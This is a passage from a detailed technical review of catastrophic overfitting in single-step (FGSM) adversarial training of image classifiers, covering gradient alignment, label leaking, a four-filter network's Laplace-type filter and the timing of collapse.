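The final perturbation is a weighted average of these corners. If the gradient keeps the same signs along the whole path, every corner is the same and the average is that corner, which has the greatest possible Euclidean length, ε√n for n pixel values. If signs change, the corners partly cancel and the average is shorter. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts call the length divided by ε√n the distortion, but Kim and colleagues use that word for an unrelated quantity, so "length ratio" is a clearer name.

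They prove an exact formula for the length ratio in terms of the angles between the sign vectors at different steps. For two steps of equal weight, with a share q of the signs changing between them, the formula reduces to √(1 − q). The ratio is 0.95 if 9% of the signs change and 0.71 if half of them change, as they would between unrelated gradients.

The length ratio, measured with a 20-step attack on three architectures at 8/255, was close to its maximum for networks trained with PGD and much lower for ordinarily trained ones. In a network trained with FGSM for 30 epochs, the length ratio of a ten-step Frank-Wolfe attack fell when accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. The ratio stayed high throughout training on Frank-Wolfe examples.

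A two-step attack was enough to reveal the collapse, even though it fooled the network only 16% of the time. On 1,000 test images, its length ratios were high at epoch 15, when the network was most robust, began to fall at about epoch 23, and eventually clustered at low values.

The reason is that, with the usual step sizes, the attack's first step goes all the way to the FGSM corner, so the attack computes its second gradient at exactly the point used in single-step training. The length ratio of the two-step attack therefore compares the gradient signs at the image with those at its FGSM example. The alignment measure of Teymourian and colleagues compares gradients at nearly the same two points.

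The length ratio depends only on signs, so it does not measure how much damage a perturbation does. A short average does not necessarily mean that the most damaging perturbation lies close to the image, because cancellation between opposite corners shortens the average wherever that perturbation lies. A short average is best read as further evidence that the gradient turns along the attack path, though this evidence is not independent of the attack cosine, which also counts changes of sign.

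### Perturbed images that are easier to classify

An attack that merely fails should leave images about as easy to classify as before. In collapsed networks, FGSM often makes them easier.

Kurakin and colleagues had seen this in 2016, in an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with FGSM examples in half of each batch. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) also reports it in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. The table adds results from Kim and colleagues for random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of downsized ImageNet photographs. All the attacks have a radius of 8/255.

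| Images | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | FGSM and clean images | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Random-start FGSM | 84.5% | 95.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Random-start FGSM | 26.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | FGSM | 75.9% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | FGSM | 79.2% | 99.5% |

Kim and colleagues also applied FGSM only to the CIFAR-10 test images that the network already classified correctly. Accuracy was 84.4%, almost the same as clean accuracy, so FGSM hardly ever turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. The gain from 84.4% to 95.1% came from images that the network had misclassified before the attack, and FGSM corrected about two thirds of them.

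Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, counted the training examples whose loss is lower after the attack's gradient step than at the random starting point. They call these examples abnormal.

A network trained with random-start FGSM at 16/255 collapsed in epoch 9. The number of abnormal examples rose to about 19 times its earlier level in that epoch and to about 66 times in the next. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero in 18 updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. The attack also changed the class scores of abnormal examples about 13 times as much in epoch 9 as it had earlier, and 62 times as much at the peak. The scores of normal examples started to change more only one epoch later.

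A few abnormal examples existed before the collapse, and plots at epoch 8 show that the loss was more nonlinear around them than around normal examples. Lin and colleagues therefore propose a vicious circle, in which training on abnormal examples makes the loss more nonlinear and so creates more of them. When they tested this by removing the abnormal examples from training, the collapse was delayed but still happened. Training on these examples thus seems to speed up the collapse without being its root cause, since the loss kept becoming more nonlinear even when they were removed.

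### A bend in the loss or a label in the perturbation

The gain in accuracy has two competing explanations. The simpler one involves only the shape of the loss, which may curve down towards the FGSM example and be lower there than at the original image, as in the one-pixel example.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) had an early form of this explanation.

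The networks in that 2017 work trained on perturbations aimed at the class the network considered least likely. These perturbations do not use the true label, yet accuracy under FGSM could still exceed clean accuracy. The correlation between the gradient at the image and the gradient at its FGSM example, averaged over 128 test images, became slightly negative for steps between about 1/255 and 3/255. Beyond such a point, going further in the original direction lowers the loss.

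The other explanation is label leaking, which Kurakin et al. proposed in 2016. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so a network may learn to recover the label from the perturbation. Kurakin et al. found the effect vanished when neither the training attack nor the test attack used the true label. It also vanished when the attack took several steps, presumably because the resulting perturbations are less predictable.

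Zhao, Zhang and colleagues develop the idea in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), arguing that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, shared by all images in that class, and that a collapsed network relies on these triggers.

Their main evidence is an experiment with a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the running average for its class. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ended training at 0% accuracy under PGD-10 without the penalty and at 34% with it. The penalty also prevented the collapse on a second architecture, on CIFAR-100 and with another single-step method. But penalizing the gradient's direction could easily make the loss less curved as well, and that might be why the penalty works. As written, the penalty depends on the weights only through the signs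 of the gradient, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the implementation presumably replaces the signs with something smoother.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

The shape of the loss along the attack direction cannot show whether curvature causes catastrophic overfitting, because the network's recognition of the label could itself produce the curvature. Suppose a network has lost its robustness and recognises the label pattern only when the pattern is strong. A short FGSM step will fool it, as it would fool any ordinary network, but a long step will reveal the label. Accuracy will then dip and recover as the step grows, which matches the measured profiles.

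He and colleagues ran a better test by giving each image a random label, running FGSM against that label, and checking whether the network then predicted it. An FGSM step against a label should make that label less likely, so a network that had learned nothing about the perturbations would predict it less than 10% of the time. There would also be no reason to expect a higher rate if training had bent the loss only around correctly labelled examples. After the collapse, the rate rose to more than 90% for a network trained at 16/255 and about 40% for one trained at 8/255.

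They also tracked the predicted probabilities for one test image as the step grew. The probability of the label used in the attack fell at short steps but rose near the full step, whether the label was right or wrong. This is hard to explain unless the perturbation carries the label, at least at 16/255. At 8/255, most of the random labels could not be read from the perturbation, so a bend in the loss without a readable label may account for part of the gain there.

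In another experiment, He and colleagues took a collapsed ResNet-18 and removed the first-layer channel whose output varied most. FGSM accuracy fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Doing the same to a network that had not collapsed lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. The collapsed network's high FGSM accuracy evidently depended on one small part of the network, as it would if that part detected label patterns. But a bend in the loss could also depend on one channel.

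The evidence that perturbations of the same class share a trigger is weaker than the evidence that the network can read the label from a perturbation. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations for different classes were well separated in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform. Shared triggers should have had the opposite effect on both the separation between classes and the similarity within them. The label could still be readable without a common pattern if its code varied with the image, because the network computes the perturbation from its own gradient and may be able to decode it.

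A direct test would be to add the perturbation computed for one image to other images. If the perturbation for a cat made the network classify a photograph of a ship as a cat, the trigger would be universal. If it worked only on its own image, the code would be specific to that image. If it had no effect on any image unless the label was the true one, the bend explanation would be better. Zhao and colleagues leave extracting triggers and trying to induce a collapse with them to future work.

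He and colleagues consider label reading a possible primary cause of the collapse, but their random-label score kept rising gradually after robustness was lost. The same pattern could appear if the network lost its robustness first and then learned to read the perturbations because its training no longer discouraged this. They measured the score once per epoch, which is too coarse to show which came first.

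## A network with four filters

The deep networks in most of these experiments have millions of weights, so it is hard to find the ones that make the loss nonlinear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore looked for catastrophic overfitting in a network with only four filters, so they could inspect each one. The small network overfit much as the deep networks do, and they traced most of its nonlinearity to a single filter.

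### The network and its collapse

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at many positions in the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The filters here cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so each has 27 weights. The results pass through a ReLU, and one fully connected layer turns them into class scores. The network has no pooling layer to average neighbouring positions, so each filter has separate outgoing weights for every position.

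Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained this network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, using plain FGSM at ε = 10/255. Around epoch 6, PGD accuracy fell suddenly while FGSM accuracy rose. The PGD loss grew by an order of magnitude as the FGSM loss fell, and gradient alignment and the attack cosine dropped sharply. The same pattern occurred in the ResNet-18.

Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not require depth or a very large number of parameters. The small network also has no batch normalisation or skip connections, so an explanation that relies on either cannot be general.

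### The filter that amplifies noise

After the collapse, one of the four filters, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion label w₄, was a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector in image processing. In its simplest form, the Laplace filter is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-4&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter compares a pixel with its four neighbours. Its weights add up to zero, so the output is zero wherever brightness is uniform and large at edges or where a single pixel stands out. Random noise makes many single pixels stand out, so the filter amplifies it. In w₄, the weights for red and green had this pattern.

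Suppose a Laplace filter and a filter that averages its nine pixels are both scaled so that their weights have Euclidean length 1. On a uniform patch of brightness 0.5, the averaging filter gives 1.5 and the Laplace filter gives 0. Uniform noise of up to 10/255 per pixel typically changes either output by about 0.023. This is negligible compared with 1.5, but for the Laplace filter the noise alone determines whether the output is positive and passes through the ReLU.

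The learned filters behaved in the same way. Before Andriushchenko and Flammarion added noise, the output of w₄ for one test image stayed within about 0.035 of zero. Afterwards, it spread to about 0.2 in either direction. The input gradient of the whole network changed greatly, although the outputs of the other three filters hardly changed.

From the collapse to the end of training, w₄ kept its direction, but it and its outgoing weights grew much larger than the other filters and their outgoing weights. The colour scales in the published plots show the approximate size of the largest weights.

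| Weights | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter w₁, green | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Laplace-type filter w₄, green | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Laplace-type filter w₄, red | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

At epoch 6, when the network collapsed, the weights of w₄ were about as large as those of w₁. Most of the growth in w₄ came later, after the network had lost its robustness, so it may be largely a consequence of the collapse. However, snapshots taken once per epoch do not show what happened during epoch 6.

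Multiplying a filter and its bias by the same positive number never changes whether the ReLU passes on the filter's output, so a larger w₄ is no more sensitive to noise than a smaller one with the same direction. But a larger filter contributes more to the input gradient. The direction of w₄ made its contribution unstable, and its size made that contribution dominate the gradient of the whole network.

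### Removing the filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then set w₄ to zero in the collapsed network. Gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. Evidently, nearly all of the misalignment came from w₄, and the other three filters were still about as linear as the whole network had been.

The small network was training soundly with FGSM at an alignment of 0.71, whereas the ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.95 just before it collapsed. This is further evidence that no fixed level of alignment separates healthy networks from collapsing ones.

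They do not report the network's accuracy under FGSM or PGD after the removal, so it is unclear whether FGSM became an effective attack again or whether the network regained any robustness. They also do not report removing one of the other filters for comparison, though that seems unlikely to have raised alignment as much.

It is also unclear whether the collapse would have happened without w₄. Testing this would require a training run that prevents such a filter from forming, and one of the other three might then take its place. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that a single filter can account for most of the nonlinearity in a network that has already collapsed. This is slightly narrower than their conclusion that even a single filter can cause catastrophic overfitting.

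### Gradient alignment with one filter

Because w₄ dominated the gradient, they analysed a network with a single filter, in which gradient alignment has a simple formula. Divide the image into k patches that do not overlap, and let z_j be the pixel values in patch j. The network has one output,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_j\,\max\big(\langle w,z_j\rangle+b,\,0\big)+c,$$

where w is the filter, b its bias, u_j the outgoing weight for patch j, and c a constant. The filter is active on a patch if the ReLU passes on its output there. Let a_j equal 1 if the filter is active on patch j of the original image and 0 if not, and let a′_j be the same for the image with noise η:

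$$a_j=\mathbb{1}\big[\langle w,z_j\rangle+b\ge0\big],\qquad a'_j=\mathbb{1}\big[\langle w,z_j+\eta_j\rangle+b\ge0\big]$$

The gradient of f with respect to the pixels of patch j is u_j w if the filter is active there, and zero otherwise. With the usual loss for two classes, the loss gradient is this gradient multiplied by a number whose sign does not change, so the cosine is the same. Multiplying the two gradients patch by patch gives

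$$\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)=\frac{\sum_j u_j^2\,a_j\,a'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2\,a_j}\ \sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2\,a'_j}}$$

The numerator sums the squared outgoing weights of the patches on which the filter is active both before and after the noise. The two sums in the denominator do the same for the patches active before the noise and for those active after it. The filter w itself cancels out, so alignment depends only on which patches it is active on before and after the noise, and on their outgoing weights.

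Suppose there are 100 patches, the number of whole 3 × 3 patches that fit into a CIFAR-10 image, and all the outgoing weights are equal. The formula then reduces to the number of shared patches divided by the square root of the product of the other two counts.

| Filter | Active before noise | Active after noise | Active both times | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |
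| Noise-sensitive, almost always inactive on the original image | 2 | 50 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Noise-sensitive, active on half of the original image | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |

An ordinary filter gives strong outputs, so noise switches it on or off for only a few patches. A filter whose output is usually just below zero is active on almost no patches of the original image, but noise activates it on about half the patches. The two patches that were active at the start are still active, but they now contribute only a small part of the gradient.

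The last row shows that sensitivity to noise alone does not make alignment very low. If noise completely determined the filter's output, but the filter were active on half of the patches both before and after the noise, alignment would still be 0.5. Alignment gets close to zero only if the filter is also mostly inactive on the original image. This was true of w₄, whose output, including its bias, was mostly negative. For the formula to give 0.08 with half of the patches active after the noise, the filter would have to be active on only about one patch in a hundred beforehand.

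A single-step attack can miss w₄ because, on patches where the filter is inactive, it contributes nothing to the gradient at the image. FGSM therefore chooses the signs for those pixels from the other filters alone. PGD moves the image a little and recomputes the gradient, so its later steps take w₄ into account on the many patches where it has become active. This resembles the single-ReLU example, in which the loss has no curvature at the image and a kink a short distance away.

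The formula does not account for the real network's ten outputs. Their weighting in the loss gradient shifts as the predicted probabilities change, so noise can turn the gradient even when the active patches stay the same. Like gradient alignment, the formula concerns a random point rather than the FGSM example, so it does not explain why the loss on that example is low.

### Why training starts with a working attack

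Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that a randomly initialised network of this kind has high gradient alignment. Their lemma assumes m filters whose weights, incoming and outgoing, are independent draws from normal distributions centred on zero, with no biases. It also assumes patches with p ≥ 2 pixel values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and uniform noise within the ball. As the numbers of patches and filters grow without limit,

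$$\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\ \ge\ \max\left\{1-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-s^2/\varepsilon^2}\Big]^{1/2},\ \tfrac12\right\}\qquad\text{where } s=\Big\langle \tfrac{w}{\|w\|_2},\,z\Big\rangle.$$

The quantity s is the output of a filter scaled to length 1. If s is usually large compared with ε, the exponential is close to zero and the bound is close to 1.

The proof first expands the cosine into a sum over pairs of filters. The outgoing weights are independent and have mean zero, so the terms for pairs of different filters cancel in the limit. The remaining terms have the same form as the single-filter formula, averaged over random filters.

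A random filter and its negative are equally likely, so each filter is active on half of the patches on average, with or without noise. The two factors in the denominator are therefore equal, and the alignment is the probability that a filter active on a patch stays active after noise is added, with longer filters counting for more.

The noise is symmetric, so it is at least as likely to leave an active filter active as to switch it off. This gives the bound of 0.5 for every ε. For the stronger bound, Andriushchenko and Flammarion use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent bounded terms is far from its mean. The probability that the noise switches off a filter with scaled output s is at most exp(−s²/2ε²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates this exponential from the lengths of the filters, which produces the square root and the factor of √2.

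The bound is loose. With 27 values per patch and ε = 10/255, it guarantees an alignment of only about 0.7, but the limiting alignment is about 0.99 if s and the noise are treated as normally distributed. In the paper's simulation of a network with 100 patches and four filters, alignment stayed high at radii up to 0.1, although it varied noticeably between random draws.

The uniform distribution of the patches is unrealistic, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, but this probably matters little. A random filter is equally likely to point in any direction, so it is rarely close to perpendicular to a given patch, whatever the patch looks like. The scaled output s is therefore usually large compared with ε unless the patch is very dark. Training has to produce a filter that is nearly perpendicular to most patches before noise can control its output. A Laplace filter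 meets this condition because it is exactly perpendicular to any patch of uniform colour.

The lemma explains why FGSM works at the start of training, when the weights are still random. It is consistent with the measured alignment of 0.85 in the untrained ResNet-18, though it does not cover deep networks. It also shows how far the collapsed weights are from random ones, because the small network's alignment after the collapse is far below 0.5. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give it as 0.08 in one place and 0.12 in another.

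The lemma does not explain why the attack keeps working for the next five epochs or why it then fails, because after the first updates the weights are no longer independent and the cancellation between filters is no longer guaranteed. High alignment at initialization does not ensure high alignment later. An ordinarily trained network starts from the same kind of random weights, yet FGSM usually ends up a poor approximation to the worst attack on it.

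### Looking for the filter in deep networks

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse of deep networks to particular filters. Several later groups found that the collapse depends on a small part of the network, often in its early layers, but removing that part did not immediately restore robustness.

The closest parallel is an experiment by He and colleagues. The Laplace filter prompted them to look at the first layer of a ResNet-18. After the collapse, a few channels had a much higher variance than before, and many others had almost none. The high-variance channels also had the most variable weights. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these channels respond to high-frequency patterns. Similarly, in the small network, w₄ grew while an ordinary filter shrank.

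Removing the channel with the highest variance made FGSM effective again, but accuracy under PGD stayed close to zero. Setting the channel's weights to zero and continuing training quickly restored robustness for some epochs, but the network then collapsed again.

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the layers of a ResNet-18 trained with random-start FGSM at 16/255. The researchers added random changes to the weights of one layer at a time and measured the effect on the loss. Before catastrophic overfitting, the early layers were less sensitive than the later ones. As it began, the early layers became sensitive first and ended up the most distorted. Their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify an input, nearly tripled.

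They also removed the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers. This lowered the collapsed network's FGSM accuracy by 22 points but raised its PGD accuracy only to 2.65%, whereas PGD-10 training reaches about 31% at the same radius. Removing the smallest weights made almost no difference, and removing large weights from the last layers had less effect than removing them from the early ones.

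| Network | What the researchers removed | Effect on the attack | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four filters, ε = 10/255 | Filter w₄ | Gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71 | Not reported |
| ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 | One first-layer channel | FGSM accuracy fell from 99.3% to 13.0% | Close to zero |
| ResNet-18, ε = 16/255 | Largest 10% of weights in the first five layers | FGSM accuracy fell by 22 points | 2.65% |

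The results for deep networks suggest that removing the filter from the four-filter network would probably have made FGSM a useful attack again without making the network robust, because the other filters had trained for many epochs against an attack that no longer worked. The network would have needed more training to become robust again. This fits the curvature explanation, but it does not show whether the nonlinearity or the loss of robustness came first.

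Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, selected channels by how much their outputs differed between clean and adversarial images. After the collapse, a few channels of a ResNet-18 showed very large differences, and they were the same channels for different images. Masking these channels made the network much more accurate on adversarial examples and hardly affected its clean accuracy. But the attacks had targeted the unmasked network, so the result shows where those perturbations had their effect but doesn't establish that the masked network was robust. An attacker could compute new perturbations for the masked network.

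Interventions during training give better evidence, because they test whether the collapse depends on such a filter forming. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, penalised the change that the adversarial perturbation causes in the first convolutional layer's output, which directly discourages filters like w₄. At 8/255, their ResNet-18 did not collapse and reached 46.9% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. At 16/255 it reached 25.1%, compared with 0% for plain FGSM training. The penalty covers only the first layer, so that layer's response to small perturbations evidently matters. But a smaller response there also reduces the changes in later layers, which could make the loss more linear even if no Laplace-type filter is involved.

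Two of their other changes relate to the single-filter formula, in which alignment falls because noise switches ReLUs on and off. Smooth activation functions, which have no abrupt switch, greatly reduced or prevented the collapse at 8/255, and smoother functions gave more stable training. Increasing the first layer's stride from one pixel to two, which applies the filters at fewer positions, also prevented the collapse at 8/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 16/255.

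Zhao and colleagues found that the first layers do not fully explain the collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 at 12/255 and penalised differences in activation at five points in the network, one point at a time. Only the penalty at the second point prevented the collapse.

Large weights also seem to matter beyond the first layer. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports that collapsed networks have some convolutional weights far from their layer's average. A penalty on these outliers kept all three runs of random-start FGSM stable at 16/255, with a final accuracy of 36% under PGD-10. An ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent the collapse. A few very large weights may therefore matter more than the total size of the weights, as one would expect if a few oversized filters dominated the gradient. But the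 outlier penalty applies to every convolutional layer, so these results do not show which filters are responsible.

### Why training would learn such a filter

One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked why FGSM training produces a noise-sensitive filter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show what such a filter does to the gradient, but they do not explain how it arises during training.

The label-reading account of He and colleagues may explain why w₄ kept growing after the collapse. To read the label from the perturbation, a network needs a filter that responds strongly to small pixel changes and weakly to the photograph, as a Laplace filter does. Once FGSM perturbations encode the label, making the filter and its outgoing weights larger would increase the network's confidence on its training examples. Nobody has checked whether the four-filter network could read labels, though it would be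 easy to test by attacking the network with random labels before and after removing w₄.

High-frequency detail in the photographs might also encourage a Laplace-type filter. But Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that removing this detail from the training images prevented catastrophic overfitting at a perturbation size of 8/255 but not at 16/255. Their preprocessing does not remove high frequencies from the perturbations, so a Laplace-type filter could still detect a signal there.

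Both suggestions assume that the filter lowers the training loss. In Pan's account of weight drift, a noise-sensitive filter can appear without lowering the loss, as long as training does not penalize it. FGSM is poorly suited to penalizing a filter that is inactive on most of the original image. The four-filter results are compatible with either view, because the published measurements include the filter's weights at the end of each epoch but not how the training loss changed as the filter formed.

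## What changes first within the collapsing epoch

Accuracy curves with one point per epoch do not show the order of events during a collapse, so several groups have measured networks every few batches. In the two sets of measurements that bear most directly on the order, the gradients start to turn between 50 and 300 weight updates before robust accuracy falls. Pan accepts this order but argues that the turning is a sign of an earlier drift of the weights that hardly affects the training loss.

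### Collapses too short for an epoch curve

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li et al., 2020) compared two 30-epoch runs of random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10. One collapsed at about epoch 26, while the other looked sound when measured once per epoch. Measuring test accuracy every 10 batches over the last five epochs showed that the second run had also suddenly lost its robustness, but had regained it within a few batches.

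They tested whether a working attack was enough for such a recovery. They trained without a random start, tracked PGD accuracy on held-out images, and switched the training attack to PGD for a few batches whenever that accuracy dropped sharply. The network collapsed several times and recovered each time. The final version of the method restores the random start and trains on ten-step PGD examples for 20 batches whenever the accuracy drops by more than 10 points.

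If 20 batches can restore robustness, the network has probably not moved far from a robust one when the collapse begins. Short collapses also make it harder to tell what changed first, because the collapse visible in an epoch curve may be the last of several.

### A cosine that costs almost nothing

Teymourian and colleagues designed their measure, PertAlign, to be cheap enough to compute at every batch. For an image x, a random start η and an attack step δ, it is

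$$\text{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta),\ \nabla_x\ell(x+\eta+\delta)\big).$$

PertAlign compares the gradient the attack uses to choose its step with the gradient at the point the step reaches. Like gradient alignment, it falls from 1 as curvature changes the gradient's direction.

Single-step training already runs two backward passes, one for the attack and one to update the weights. The second normally stops at the first layer's weights, but continuing it to the pixels gives a second input gradient. The only remaining step is to compute the cosine between the two input gradients. By comparison, gradient alignment needs a gradient at an extra point, and the attack cosine needs a full multi-step attack.

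Teymourian and colleagues tracked PertAlign and several other quantities through a collapse in FGSM training on CIFAR-10.

| Quantity | When it visibly changes |
|---|---|
| PertAlign | Starts to fall at about batch 3775 |
| Gradient alignment | Starts to fall at about batch 3775 |
| Linear approximation error at random points | Starts to rise at about the same time, but peaks much later |
| Accuracy under FGSM and under PGD | Part at about batch 3825 |
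| Share of abnormal examples, whose loss the attack lowers | Rises after the accuracies part |
| Difference between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images | Rises after the accuracies part |

The paper is inconsistent about the third row. The caption of its main figure lists the linear approximation error among the quantities that react later, but the appendix says the error starts to rise as alignment falls. This difference may be because the error has no upper limit, and the researchers had to shift and rescale its logarithm to make the early rise visible.

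For about 50 batches, the gradient was changing direction while the two attacks still gave similar accuracy. Abnormal examples appeared later, so in this run the gradients began to change direction before the loss had curved enough to make perturbed images easier to classify. Such examples may still speed up the collapse once it has begun, as Lin, Yu and Liu proposed.

The evidence for the 50-batch lead is weak because it comes from a single run, and the researchers judged by eye when the curves separated. Their plots for other datasets, networks and training methods show PertAlign and PGD accuracy falling together, and in one run both fell, recovered and fell again. These plots support the link between the two quantities but do not show which changed first.

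### Pan's record of the collapse

Pan's study of the order of events is the most detailed. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches and also kept a running average of past weights. In further runs, Pan took measurements every 50 batches or saved the weights every 25.

In the finer measurements, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. If both perturbations lie at corners of the ball, this means the share of pixel values that the two attacks moved in opposite directions grew from about 10% to 34%. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell only after that, within about 75 batches.

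This warning period is several times longer than the one Teymourian and colleagues saw. Part of the difference may come from using different measures. The attack cosine depends on the signs of the gradient entries, and the smallest entries change sign first, so the cosine can fall while the gradient's direction has barely changed.

Pan's figures are also hard to reconcile. In the run with a checkpoint every 100 batches, the attack cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint and 0.00 at the next. A decline lasting 200 to 300 batches should already have lowered the first value. The curves that show the longer warning are smoothed, which can make a sudden drop look gradual, and they may come from different runs. I trust the order of the changes more than the length of the warning, because two groups found the same order with different measures.

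Pan also looked for earlier signs. Over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of the attack cosine rose by a factor of 150 to 280, and successive values became more alike. Systems close to a tipping point often behave this way because they recover more slowly from small disturbances. However, a steady decline has the same two effects, and these 3,000 batches include the decline.

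Images lose their robustness at different times during the collapse. Pan followed 1,000 held-out images and recorded when each permanently lost its robustness. About 16% of the images that were robust at the start lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images on which the healthy network had a small margin, meaning that the correct class scored only slightly higher than the next best. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

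A cosine changes continuously, whereas accuracy changes only when an image crosses a class boundary. Robustness could therefore weaken for many images before PGD accuracy visibly falls, which may explain part of why the cosine changes first. Comparing the cosine with the gap between the FGSM and PGD losses would be fairer, since that gap also changes continuously.

### A path on which the training loss hardly changes

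Pan's main claim concerns the weights. Let w be the current weights and w̄ their running average. Pan evaluated networks on the straight line between them,

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at each point. On every line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level. On the six lines from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77% of its value, with most of the loss beyond 60 to 80% of the way.

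Pan calls such directions blind. The expected weight update along a direction is proportional to the slope of the training loss, so if the loss is nearly flat, training neither pushes the weights that way nor pulls them back. Random variation between batches can then carry them out of the robust region, so on this account the collapse comes from random drift rather than descent to a better minimum.

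How flat the loss looks depends on how it is measured. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which in its usual form sets the target probability to 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the nine others. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it cannot fall below about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. If the loss were 1.8, a 7.5% change would be 0.135, more than a third of the gap between the loss and its minimum. The loss may therefore respond to the drift more than the percentage suggests, though still much less than robustness does.

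Label smoothing also weakens Pan's example of a blind direction. In this example, which Pan describes as a sketch and not a proof, a change to the last layer widens the margins without changing any prediction, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes and attacks with few steps stall. With smoothing of 0.4, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.8 and rises beyond it, so training would counteract such a change.

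Other runs suggest that the training loss does eventually change. In the four-filter network, the FGSM loss fell as the PGD loss rose. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18, accuracy under FGSM doubled in the epoch of the collapse. Pan's curves cover only a few hundred batches after the collapse, so they may end while the weights are still drifting, before they settle where the network exploits the weak attack.

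### Why the average survives

At every update, the running average of the weights keeps 99.95% of its previous value and takes the rest from the new weights. The averaged weights kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 while the current weights collapsed. Pan interprets this as evidence that the drift has no consistent direction, so averaging cancels it.

A simpler reason is that the average changes slowly. It spans about 2,000 updates, and the last 75 make up less than 4% of it, so any quick change, random or systematic, would barely affect it.

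The mathematical argument has a related problem. Pan states that after T updates, the squared length of the averaged drift shrinks in proportion to 1/T, while that of the drift itself grows in proportion to T. The first claim is true of an average of T independent steps, but the running average is an average of positions. For a random walk, the squared length of the averaged position also grows with T, about a third as fast as that of the walk itself. The average should therefore follow the weights with a delay.

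Longer runs mostly show the same pattern. Pan examined published training curves for many fast methods and found 11 collapses on CIFAR-10. In four of them the average also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other seven it did not collapse before training ended. On CIFAR-100 the average collapsed in all nine cases.

Earlier results for weight averaging with random-start FGSM were also discouraging. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), a weight-averaged ResNet-18 had 50.55% accuracy under PGD-50 at its best checkpoint but 0.0% at its last. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that simply adding existing averaging methods to this kind of training did not improve robustness.

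Pan's remedy resets the weights to the average when accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying training method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it. Mean accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.45%.

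The reset happened in only one of these four runs, so only that run is evidence that it can rescue a network. For the same seed, a reset at a fixed epoch worked about as well, reaching 49.99%. Raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average was no longer good enough, and the run ended at 7.94%. Pan notes that seeing no collapse in four runs is statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

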